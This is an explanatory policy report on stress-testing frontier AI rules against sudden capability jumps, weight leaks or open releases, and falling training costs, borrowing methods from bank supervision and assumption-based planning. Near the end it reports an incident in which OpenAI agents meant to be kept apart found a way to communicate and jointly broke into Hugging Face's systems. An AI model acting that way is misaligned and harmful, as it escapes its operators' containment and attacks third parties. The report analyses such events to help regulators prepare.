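# Stress-testing AI regulation against capability jumps, leaks, open releases and falling costs

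## The rules being tested and the three shocks

AI regulation consists of the laws, government programmes and agreements that public authorities use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence may do. Much of the newest regulation concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers and officials in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom created most of it between 2023 and 2026, while the technology was changing, so they had to guess how it would develop. A stress test checks whether a rule would still work if they guessed wrong and a severe but possible event, called a shock, occurred.

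The tester has to ask whether a rule would still work if the change came in a week instead of over two years. Suppose a rule requires any company that trains a very large model to notify a regulator before release, and then gives the regulator's staff 30 days to examine the model. Over two years, the staff can learn to test for a new danger and the legislature can amend its definition of "very large". If the change takes only a week, the regulator has to respond with its existing text, staff and powers, and the 30-day examination lasts longer than the change itself.

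### Models, weights and computing power

A developer trains a model by running software that works through huge quantities of text and other data and adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions improve. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has close to 120 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model, even if they had no part in making it.

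Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. Ten thousand chips that each complete 10¹⁵ operations a second, running continuously for 100 days, perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most published estimates cover only the final run of the main training phase, while EU law also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, so figures for the same model can differ.

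A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. California's is 10²⁶ FLOP, and later modifications of the model count towards it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The imaginary training run above would fall just short of that threshold but well past the EU's, which is 10²⁵ FLOP. A model that reaches the EU threshold may count as posing systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, according to the digital policy project CADE's summary in *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Crossing a threshold is an example of a trigger, a fact that makes a rule apply. Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training and an inspector can verify it afterwards,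 and because the expense of large runs keeps universities and small firms below the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds* recommends them only as a filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, with some way to update the number.

Developers also choose how widely to share the models they train. In an open-weight release, a developer lets anyone download the weights. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first such release since GPT-2 (*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). The most restricted option is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model it has not released, for example to write software for the model's successor. A rule triggered only by release does not cover that use. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House, would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment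 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

### Who regulates whom

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. The European Commission enforces those duties under powers scheduled to begin in August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties and must notify the Commission's AI Office.

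The US federal arrangement is formally voluntary. Under the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government early access, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, also examines unreleased models by agreement with their makers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. The company, saying it had no choice, took them down for everyone until officials relented weeks later, Newsday (2026) reported. *The Many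 Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the federal framework a "de facto" licensing system.

California and New York have laws regulating developers of frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

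The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government, which founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models with the consent of the companies that make them. It has no statutory power to demand a model, so its testing imposes no binding duty on anyone.

### Three kinds of sudden change

A capability jump is a gain in what AI can do that is well above the previous trend, equal to months or years of ordinary progress arriving at once. One reason to take this possibility seriously is that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, but its practical abilities are much harder to predict from compute. *The role of compute thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its first versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance rose well above chance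 at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Critics answer that such leaps come from the scoring. If an examiner gives no credit for a nearly correct sum, steady improvement looks sudden. The objection matters for forecasting, since a finer measure might have given warning, but less for the harm itself. Harm is often all-or-nothing too; for example, an intruder either gets into a computer network or doesn't.

A model's capabilities can jump without any new training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) describes how a finished model can become more capable when its operator uses more computing power on each answer, builds better software around it, or connects it to assets that other users cannot get. A model could therefore pass its examination in March and be much more capable by June, with the same weights and the same training compute. Under the imaginary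 30-day rule, the regulator would still know which company to contact, but its information about the model would be out of date.

A leak or an open release changes who holds the model but not the model itself. A theft and a deliberate publication differ in law and in visibility, since a company announces a release while a thief has good reason to keep quiet. Once copies circulate, though, the regulator's position is much the same. Holders can modify the weights, host them and pass them on where the original developer can neither see nor stop it, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats open-weight release as irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which is friendly to openness and calls open-weight models a powerful driver of innovation, also describes the access they create as permanent. Anthropic could switch off its two models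 in June 2026 because users reached them through the company's own service, but nobody can do that to a downloaded file. The imaginary rule might have worked perfectly up to that point, with notice given and the examination complete, and the new holders would still have no obligations to the regulator because they had not trained a model.

A cost collapse changes who can build a capable model. Costs also fall in ordinary times. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. That is a factor of about 6.3 over two years, so a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵. A legislature can keep up with that pace by revising its threshold from time to time. The shock is a fall at least that large within days. A developer unknown to the regulator can then train a dangerous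 model without crossing the threshold that triggers notification. After a leak, the regulator can at least consult the original developer's test records, but after a cost collapse there may be no developer with such records.

The shocks can overlap. A large open release is also a fall in cost for anyone who starts from the downloaded weights, since they avoid most of the expense of training. It still makes sense to apply the shocks to a rule one at a time at first, because if the rule fails under all of them together, the tester can't tell which one caused the failure.

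### The origin of the method in bank supervision

Public stress testing of banks dates from the financial crisis. In February 2009 US supervisors, led by the Federal Reserve, told the 19 largest bank holding companies to estimate their losses over two years under two economic scenarios, one based on the consensus of professional forecasters and one distinctly worse. The supervisors then challenged and adjusted the banks' figures and compared them with results from their own models. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, Fed chairman Bernanke (2009) reported that ten of the banks needed larger capital buffers and still had to raise a total of $75 billion.

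Stress tests of AI rules can also state openly how severe their scenarios are. The Federal Reserve's (2026) scenario for this year's test of 32 banks has unemployment climbing to 10 percent and house prices falling by about 30 percent. Readers may think that too harsh or too mild, but they can see exactly what the banks had to survive. Daniel Tarullo, a Fed governor at the time of the first tests, concluded that supervisors must "test to the tail, not to the mode", meaning the rare bad outcome rather than the most likely one. In *Lessons from the Crisis Stress Tests*, Tarullo (2010) recalled that in the profitable years before the crisis, too many banks and regulators had doubted that a fast, deep deterioration was possible.

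A tester also needs to fix a pass mark in advance. In 2009 each bank had to finish the bad scenario with core capital of at least 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets and common equity of at least 4 percent. The first figure came from an existing supervisory standard, but the agencies did not explain how they had sized the cushion until 6 May, one day before the results. A tester of AI rules should do so earlier. The Federal Reserve (2026) now compares results with minimum capital requirements. A rule for AI has no capital ratio, so testers may be tempted to decide afterwards what "working" meant. The pass mark has to be a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the regulator learns of the model before anyone outside the company can use it".

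A stress test of AI rules should leave probabilities out and claim only that the event is possible, because frontier AI has only a few years of history. The Federal Reserve says that its current scenarios for banks are not forecasts, and Bernanke called the 2009 assessment a "what-if" exercise. But Tarullo did give a rough probability for that first adverse scenario, a 10 to 15 percent chance that each economic variable would turn out worse than specified. Bank supervisors can make such estimates because they have a long record to draw on. Bernanke could say that the assumed two-year loss rate on loans, 9.1 percent, exceeded that of any two-year period since 1920.

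The exercise can still be useful, as the aftermath of the 2009 test suggests. Growth that year was weaker and unemployment higher than in the adverse scenario, house prices held up better, and after one of the two years the banks' losses were less than half the two-year estimate. But by November the ten banks had added more than $77 billion in common equity, which would have helped them in many recessions besides the one in the scenario.

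### Three expectations to treat as hypotheses

Most rules for frontier AI are based on three expectations: that progress is steady, that few organisations hold the strongest models, and that building such a model is expensive. Legislators had good grounds for each when they relied on it, but none is guaranteed to hold, so a tester treats all three as hypotheses.

A long trend supports the expectation of steady progress. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research cited in *The role of compute thresholds*. But compute is an input, so a regulator who uses this trend to predict what models can do has to assume that capability follows from the compute and data used in training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* disputes that these inputs will remain a sufficient guide to capability.

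Judging by the government's negotiations, the expectation that only a few companies will hold the most capable models looks sound. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House agreed dates for voluntary safety commitments with six companies in December 2026. But such an arrangement depends on those companies taking part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in the June order's coverage if major developers decline. These companies may not have a large lead, either. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, OpenAI found before releasing gpt-oss-120b that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to misuse, and leading Chinese open-weight models did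 about as well. That is only one test from the summer of 2025, and a model can come close on one test while trailing badly on others.

People most easily misunderstand each other about the high-cost hypothesis because it covers two different prices. The price of training the newest frontier model has risen steeply because developers have increased the number of operations faster than the price of each operation has fallen. Meanwhile, the price of matching a capability that the frontier reached some time ago keeps falling as algorithms improve. A rule may depend on either price. The rising price helps legislators who want to watch whoever is building the most advanced model, since few can pay it. But legislators who want to keep a particular dangerous ability out of general reach depend on the price that is falling.

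## Finding the assumptions a rule depends on

Expectations of steady progress, few model holders and high costs are too general to test against the text of a law. Each rule depends on narrower assumptions, such as how long companies wait between training a model and releasing it, which legislators seldom write down. A tester finds these assumptions by splitting the rule into parts and asking what must be true for each part to work.

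### Splitting a rule into parts

Most rules for AI developers have five parts: a trigger, a covered actor, a duty, a clock and an enforcement power. The covered actor is the person or company the rule binds. The duty is what that actor must do, and the clock is the time limit for doing it. The enforcement power is what an authority may do to make the actor comply, or to stop a danger the authority has learned about. If a part is missing, as the enforcement power is in a voluntary agreement, the tester records the gap.

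For each part of the rule, the tester lists the assumptions that must stay true for it to work, then marks every one that a capability jump, a leak or open release, or a cost collapse could change. The tester sets the pass mark before applying any shock to the rule. Then the tester applies a mild version of one shock, checks the result, and makes the shock larger until the rule fails. The smallest shock that makes the rule fail is its breakpoint.

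A rule's breakpoint, the size of shock at which it fails, is more useful than a "passed" or "failed" result. Almost any rule fails if the shock is large enough, so a failure alone mostly reflects how harsh the test was. People can agree that a rule would survive a threefold fall in costs even if they disagree about how likely a tenfold fall is.

At every size of shock, the tester asks four questions:

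1. Does the rule notice the event? Something has to set off the trigger, or the authority may never hear of the change.
2. Does it cover the actor? Whoever now builds or holds the model must have a duty under the rule.
3. Can anyone act in time? Some authority needs the power to act and enough time to use it before the harm occurs.
4. Can the action still change the outcome? An order to withdraw a model achieves little once thousands of people have downloaded it.

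A rule fails if the answer to any of these questions is no. For example, a regulator with strong powers and quick staff still can't act on a model it doesn't know exists.

### A worked example

Suppose a country requires developers to report any training run above X FLOP within 30 days of the run's end. The national authority may fine a developer that doesn't report, and it may order any developer to postpone a release. Even this short rule depends on at least seven facts.

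| Part | What must stay true | Shock that could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Training a dangerous model takes more than X FLOP | Cost collapse |
| Trigger | Models gain dangerous abilities during training, not afterwards | Capability jump |
| Covered actor | The company that trained a model is the one that controls it | Leak or open release |
| Covered actor | Every capable developer is within the authority's legal reach | Cost collapse |
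| Duty | Staff can tell from a report whether a model is dangerous | Capability jump |
| Clock | Companies keep a new model to themselves until the authority has decided | Leak or open release |
| Enforcement power | Postponing a release keeps the model out of other hands | Leak or open release |

The pass mark might be that nobody outside the company can use a model with a named dangerous ability until the authority has examined it and allowed its release. As starting figures, suppose that a model with this ability currently takes 5X FLOP to train, that companies wait 90 days after training before releasing a model, and that the authority needs 30 days to study a report and decide. The report then arrives by day 30, the decision by day 60 and the release on day 90, so the rule passes when there is no shock. Testers should check this case first, because a rule that fails without a shock has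 a problem unrelated to sudden change.

The rule's breakpoint for falling costs is a fivefold drop in the compute needed for the dangerous ability. A developer still needs 1.25X and has to report after a fourfold drop, but a fivefold drop brings the figure to exactly X, which is not above the threshold. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, ordinary progress reaches that point in about 21 months, which gives the legislature time to lower X. A large company that trains at 10X anyway would still report after the drop, but a newcomer could build the dangerous model without telling anyone.

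The timetable also has a breakpoint at 60 days. If a company cuts its wait before release from 90 days to fewer than 60, it releases the model before the authority has decided. It could even publish the weights on day 25 and send its report on day 30 without breaking the law.

Theft has no breakpoint to look for, because a single stolen copy of the weights defeats the rule whenever it is taken. If the theft happens on day 20, the authority may not have received a report yet. By day 70, it may have ordered a postponement, but the order binds only the developer.

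A capability jump after training is harder to measure. If better software gives a cleared model the dangerous ability, the developer does not have to file a new report, because there was no new training run. The closer the model was to that ability when the authority cleared it, the smaller the jump needed to make the rule fail. The authority will know how close the model was only if its staff measured this at the time.

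### Methods for finding hidden assumptions

The middle column of the table is the hard one to fill in, because people often don't realise they are making an assumption. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, developed a method for finding assumptions while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current plans or operations. They count it as important only if its being false would require significant changes to those plans.

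A review of a draft of new Army doctrine identified 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Among the published examples, only the implicit ones were arguably important. One explicit assumption was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces, but it could fight alone without changing its plans. An implicit assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and if they weren't, the whole concept would be at serious risk of failing.

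Dewar and colleagues recommend finding such assumptions by looking for choices in the text and asking what view of the world would make each choice the right one. This works well on laws. For example, giving a company 30 days to file a report, rather than three, makes sense only if little can go wrong in a month. Dewar and colleagues also require planners to set a time horizon, because any assumption could fail over a long enough period. For a test of sudden change, a reasonable horizon is the time the legislature would need to amend the rule.

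In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar renamed the important assumptions "load-bearing" and illustrated them with a dinner date. The host books a seafood restaurant without asking whether the guest eats seafood. This assumption is easy to fix once noticed, but may ruin the evening if the host overlooks it. Planners can build scenarios by supposing that a load-bearing assumption has failed, which guarantees that each scenario is relevant to the plan. The method's weakness is that nobody can know when the list of assumptions is complete. As a partial remedy, Dewar suggests showing the list to outsiders and admitting that the planners could think of no others, which encourages the outsiders to mention something obvious.

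Wind tunnelling works in the opposite direction. It starts with a set of possible futures and tests how a policy would do in each. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit*, a guide for British officials, describes a workshop of up to two hours for at most 16 people. Each group imagines that its scenario has come true and judges every policy option robust, redundant or in need of modification. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre piloted a similar process on a real proposal about patents essential to technical standards, testing five options and a baseline against scenarios for 2040. The pilot ran during the early work on the Commission's impact assessment but was not officially part of it.

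Wind tunnelling brings in officials who know how a policy works in practice and encourages them to suggest changes. It suits disruptive events such as the 2008 financial crisis and the coronavirus pandemic. In *How to stress-test EU policies*, Fernandes and Heflich (2022) judged existing assessment tools ill-equipped for such events. But participants may defend the options they already favour. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns of confirmation bias, and the Government Office for Science calls a single workshop "rough and ready". Exercises in which people act out a crisis share some of these strengths and weaknesses.

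A tester can also read a body of rules closely against a series of cases in which the AI does progressively more, or ask a language model to criticise a draft. Close reading leaves a record that other people can check. A language model costs little to use and may identify actors that the drafters forgot. For a single law, assumption-based planning is probably the best starting point, because it begins with the text and produces the list of assumptions that the other methods need.

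### Breakpoints in university AI policies

*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to locate breakpoints by close reading. Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia, including rules on assessment, privacy, appeals and research ethics. Poudyal then wrote 15 scenarios and compared each university's documents with all of them, for a total of 75 cases.

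The scenarios belong to five families, each with three levels. At the lowest level, augmentation, a person stays in control and the AI helps with tasks such as drafting. In delegation, the AI carries out a limited task and a person reviews the result. At the highest level, autonomous substitution, the AI has standing authority or acts with little review, for example by completing a semester's assessments or representing a student in an appeal.

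Poudyal scored every case from 0 to 3 on six points: whether the documents recognise the situation, whether they give someone authority to decide, whether they agree with each other, whether an affected person can follow a procedure, whether safeguards exist, and whether the university can detect change and revise its rules. Poudyal did not average the scores, so if nobody had adequate authority to decide, for example, the case counted as indeterminate however well the documents did on the other points. The breakpoint was the lowest level in a family at which such a failure appeared.

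Of the 25 cases at each level, 16 had a workable route to a decision at augmentation, four at delegation and none at autonomous substitution. The documents did not directly contradict each other in any of the 75 cases. The most common fault, in 50 cases, was that they named someone responsible, such as a lecturer or a committee, without adequate criteria or a process for deciding, which a check only for a named person would have missed.

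The documents began to fail at different points depending on the subject. They worked best for assessment, where four of the five universities had a clear answer even for delegated work. They worked worst for AI that represents or stands in for a person, where all 15 cases failed, including private help with following a lecture.

In the assessment results, two universities had their breakpoint at the lowest level, yet four of the five passed at the middle level, so at least one failed the milder case and passed the harder one. This can happen when a rule deals clearly with an extreme case and vaguely with a moderate one. A tester who stops at the first failure will miss this pattern, so a few larger shocks are worth trying too.

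Poudyal acknowledges the study's limits. One researcher wrote the scenarios, scored the cases and audited the scores, and nobody else checked the judgments. Staff may have internal procedures that aren't in the public documents, or may improvise successfully. The study also varied how much the AI did rather than how quickly the change arrived, so it found gaps in the documents but didn't test whether anyone could respond in time.

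### A compute-reporting rule in GPS-Bench

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the invented rule above. It presents a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, that measures how well language models predict whether a policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. An appendix describes an earlier system that traces how a policy might fail, and one of its examples is a rule requiring domestic cloud providers to report large training runs.

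In the example, the reporting duty applies only to providers inside the country, so a developer rents computers from a provider abroad. That provider doesn't have to report, and the authority doesn't learn of the run. Le and colleagues conclude that the rule fails because its coverage is too narrow. Higher fines would not help, because they would raise costs only for providers that already report. International reporting agreements, or a requirement that cloud providers identify their customers, would address the gap.

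Other examples in the appendix have different weak points. A rule that developers must report serious incidents depends on enforcement, because faster reports change nothing if the authority has no power to halt a system. A safety evaluation required before release goes out of date when the model later improves, unless it is repeated, and a developer that runs its own evaluation without an audit can choose an easy one.

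The system multiplies six factors: relevance, coverage of actors, verification, enforcement, timeliness and containment. An average can hide a failure on one factor. A policy that scores 0.9 on five factors and zero on the sixth averages 0.75, but its product is zero. Le and colleagues use the product to find the weakest link and do not treat it as a probability.

The compute example is an argument about a hypothetical rule, and Le and colleagues do not present the earlier system's results as findings of the new benchmark. Their checks suggest that the system is better at identifying the general kind of failure than the exact missing link. On 26 AI incident reports, its top two choices included the kind of failure the researchers had derived from the facts 20 times, but its choice of missing link matched theirs only about 19 percent of the time. For 11 past failures that had been the subject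 of official inquiries, the answers of a language model given only neutral facts matched the inquiries' findings in eight cases.

Language models may be more useful for the earlier step of listing who is involved. Across 57 cases, a model found 117 of the 125 types of actor that the researchers had recorded and added 80 others. A tester can delete an unnecessary entry more easily than notice a missing one.

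Neither work can show whether a national law would withstand a shock. University documents lack much of what surrounds a statute, such as court decisions, detailed regulations, emergency powers and other agencies. The compute rule in GPS-Bench is one sentence long, and the exact wording of a real law could reverse the result. The EU's AI Act, for example, binds companies that put models on the EU market, so a company doesn't escape it by training abroad. Le and colleagues identified a weak link but did not measure how large a shock the compute rule could survive.

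### How a test can mislead

A tester who dislikes a rule can choose a scenario that is bound to defeat it. The Government Office for Science tells workshop groups not to change a scenario to make a policy work better, and testers should not change one to make a policy work worse either. The simplest protection is to choose the shocks before reading the rule closely and to use the same shocks on every rule being compared.

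Pass marks also need to be fixed before testing begins. Poudyal fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules on 20 July 2026 and began the evaluation the next day. The tester can still correct a badly worded pass mark later, but then has to rerun every test and disclose the correction.

A regulator may also have powers that an AI law does not mention. The law may not mention stolen weights, for example, while a separate statute lets the same regulator demand documents or ask a court for an urgent order. Poudyal treated silence as neither permission nor prohibition and marked such cases indeterminate. A tester of national law should look for the power elsewhere before recording a failure. It is also a mistake to assume that an office can act just because a law names it.

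General law still applies when an AI rule fails. Someone who breaks into a company and copies its weights may have committed a crime even if no AI law covers leaks. Product law may hold a seller responsible for a dangerous system, and export controls may restrict sending technology abroad. A test that omits these laws will exaggerate the gap the failed rule leaves, but a tester who includes them has to ask the same four questions about each. For instance, a prosecutor may well convict the thief, but a conviction two years later won't retrieve the copies.

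## Choosing how large a capability jump to test

A tester finds a breakpoint by increasing the shock in steps. This is easy for costs, which can fall threefold or tenfold, but capability has no natural unit. A model that scores 70 on a programming test isn't twice as capable as one that scores 35, and different tests use different scales.

### Measuring a jump in months

The most practical unit is time. The tester takes a score that exists for many models, fits a trend line to the older ones, and works out how long ordinary progress would have taken to cover the new model's lead over that line:

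size of jump = (observed score − trend score) ÷ trend's gain per month

Suppose an index gains 1.25 points a month and a new model scores 10 points above the trend. The jump then equals eight months of progress at the trend rate (10 ÷ 1.25). The tester has to leave the new model out when fitting the trend line, because including it would pull the line upwards and make the jump look smaller.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a study of sudden advances in past technologies, expresses the same measure in years. In its worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining two units a year, so the trend would put it at 610 today. An invention that takes it to 800 is 190 units above the trend, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate.

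The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the trend line used. The *Great Eastern*, a huge civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if the size of Royal Navy ships was growing exponentially. It was only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential one. If AI progress is already speeding up, a straight line will exaggerate every new jump, so a tester should try more than one trend line and publish the range of results.

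Tests with a maximum score cause the opposite error. If the best older models already score 95 out of 100, no new model can beat them by more than five points, however capable it is. A month of progress also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. A 10-point lead equals eight months of progress on the imaginary index, but only five months on an index that gains 2 points a month.

### Jumps that only the regulator sees

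Suppose a laboratory's best internal model improves by 2 points every month, and the laboratory releases a model every six months. Outsiders see a 12-point step at each release. A line through the releases also rises by 2 points a month, so the formula gives a jump of zero. But on the day before a release, the laboratory has a model almost 12 points better than anything the regulator has seen.

If the laboratory skips a release, this hidden lead grows to 24 points. Infrequent evaluations also add to it. A regulator that examines the laboratory's newest public model once a year might do so just before a release, when that model is already six months old. By the eve of the next examination, the regulator's information is 18 months out of date and the laboratory is 36 points ahead of the model the regulator examined, even though progress has not sped up.

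Models more capable than any public one can cause harm before they are released. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later described the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that it had not intended to release, so a regulator that examined only public models would have missed it.

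A tester can tell a hidden lead from a real break in progress by asking the developer for dated scores from versions of the model saved during its development. If the scores climb at the usual pace, the jump came from the release schedule. A duty to report internal results would make hidden leads less surprising, since the developer knew about the progress all along. A real break surprises the developer too, so reporting can only help the regulator learn of it sooner. The two can also combine. If a model jumps ahead by eight months of usual progress after six months without news from the developer, the regulator falls 14 months behind.

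More frequent tests help only if they are hard enough. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggested assessing a model during training at milestones such as every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* objected that developers would have to plan the tests in advance, and that anyone who had planned coding tests a year earlier would probably have made them too easy for the models that arrived.

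### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts collected its cases to learn how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. It looked for inventions with a reputation for sudden progress, chose measurable quantities related to each, and gathered data on 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

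Some of the older data were poor, so the researchers also judged whether each trend had been clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it. Ten events produced a jump of over a century by that stricter standard. The researchers had picked trends they expected to contain jumps, so they treat the frequency of jumps in their sample as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

Neither of the two AI cases contained a ten-year jump. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The other was AlexNet, an image recognition program, which the researchers compared with only two years of earlier competition results. But ten years is a very high bar for AI. A model three years ahead of the trend could overwhelm a regulator without counting as a jump in this study.

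The study's breakdown by type of measurement may be more useful to a tester. Of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 11 had a jump of more than a century. None of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product served its purpose had a jump that large. The samples are small, but they are a reason not to assume that a jump on one AI test means an equal jump in the harm a model can do.

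Progress doesn't always return to its old pace after a jump. When the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft broke the airspeed record in 1956, it was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the record then rose by an average of 129 miles per hour a year, compared with 16 before. A regulator can eventually catch up after a single jump, but if progress also becomes eight times faster, the regulator falls further behind every month. The scenario should therefore state how fast progress continues after the jump.

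### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as developers make them larger. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first objected in a 2023 reply that such leaps come from how the tests are scored.

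For example, suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent over three generations. If the errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent, which looks much more like a jump than the steady gain per digit does.

When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted the results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. They allowed that some real discontinuities could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). Later experiments have found some that don't depend on the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured how much probability models saved during training gave to the right answers on two multiple-choice tests. Although that measure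 is continuous, the models began to improve only once their average prediction error had fallen below a certain level.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) poses a bigger problem for forecasting abilities from compute. In its experiments, models were trained to add numbers in repeated runs with different random seeds, the arbitrary values that set a run's starting point. Even on a continuous measure of error, the finished models fell into separate clusters. Two runs with the same design and amount of compute could therefore end with quite different abilities.

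The critics seem to be right about many of the original curves, but they did not show that every jump is an illusion. A tester can measure jumps with continuous scores and keep pass-or-fail scores for judging harm. The dispute was also about how capabilities change with scale, not over time. A regulator would see a steep rise with scale as a sudden jump only if a developer made its next model much larger than the last one or trained it for much longer.

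### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to only a few major technology companies, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this programme, Project Glasswing, as a way to reduce the risks of broad access. Anthropic described the model's cyber skills as a leap, but sceptics suspected exaggeration.

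Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. The research group combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

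Epoch AI gave two reasons why some people had found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 about equally good. Evaluators had run some tests on an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and on other tests both models scored too near the maximum to be told apart. Anthropic gave the Glasswing companies a much stronger version. A regulator that had examined only the early version would have missed most of the jump.

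Most of the benchmarks measured exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on discovering flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in model usage credits, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they were searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned.

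Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. A scenario in which "AI becomes seven months better at hacking" is therefore too vague. The tester has to specify which ability jumps, because a rule may define danger by one ability while the jump occurs in another.

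Observers also disagree about whether Mythos Preview broke the trend at all. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that it did not, once one allows for the model's greater size and the time since earlier models, but considers the renewed ability to increase size a break in its own right. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. For stress testing, the cause matters less than the fact that defenders and officials had to deal with a clearly better model all at once.

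Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but only because Anthropic chose to hold the model back. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic were still restricting access to this level of cyber ability in July. A tester should run the scenario once with developers voluntarily restricting access and once without, to check whether the rule depends on that choice.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the Hugging Face incident

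A regulator that had some warning of a jump needs less time to respond. The day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to do it was no surprise. Several independent benchmarks had already shown frontier models finding unknown flaws and taking over realistic simulated networks. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol (one of the OpenAI models involved) were far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index. It conceded that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

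Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, reported in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

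The benchmark results were enough to anticipate the agents' skills, but not how many agents there would be or how they would work together. A six-month jump on an index might therefore cause an event that looks like much more than six months of progress. The tester can account for this by specifying how many copies of the model are running and whether they can work together, as well as how capable each one is.

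### Forecasts of faster AI research

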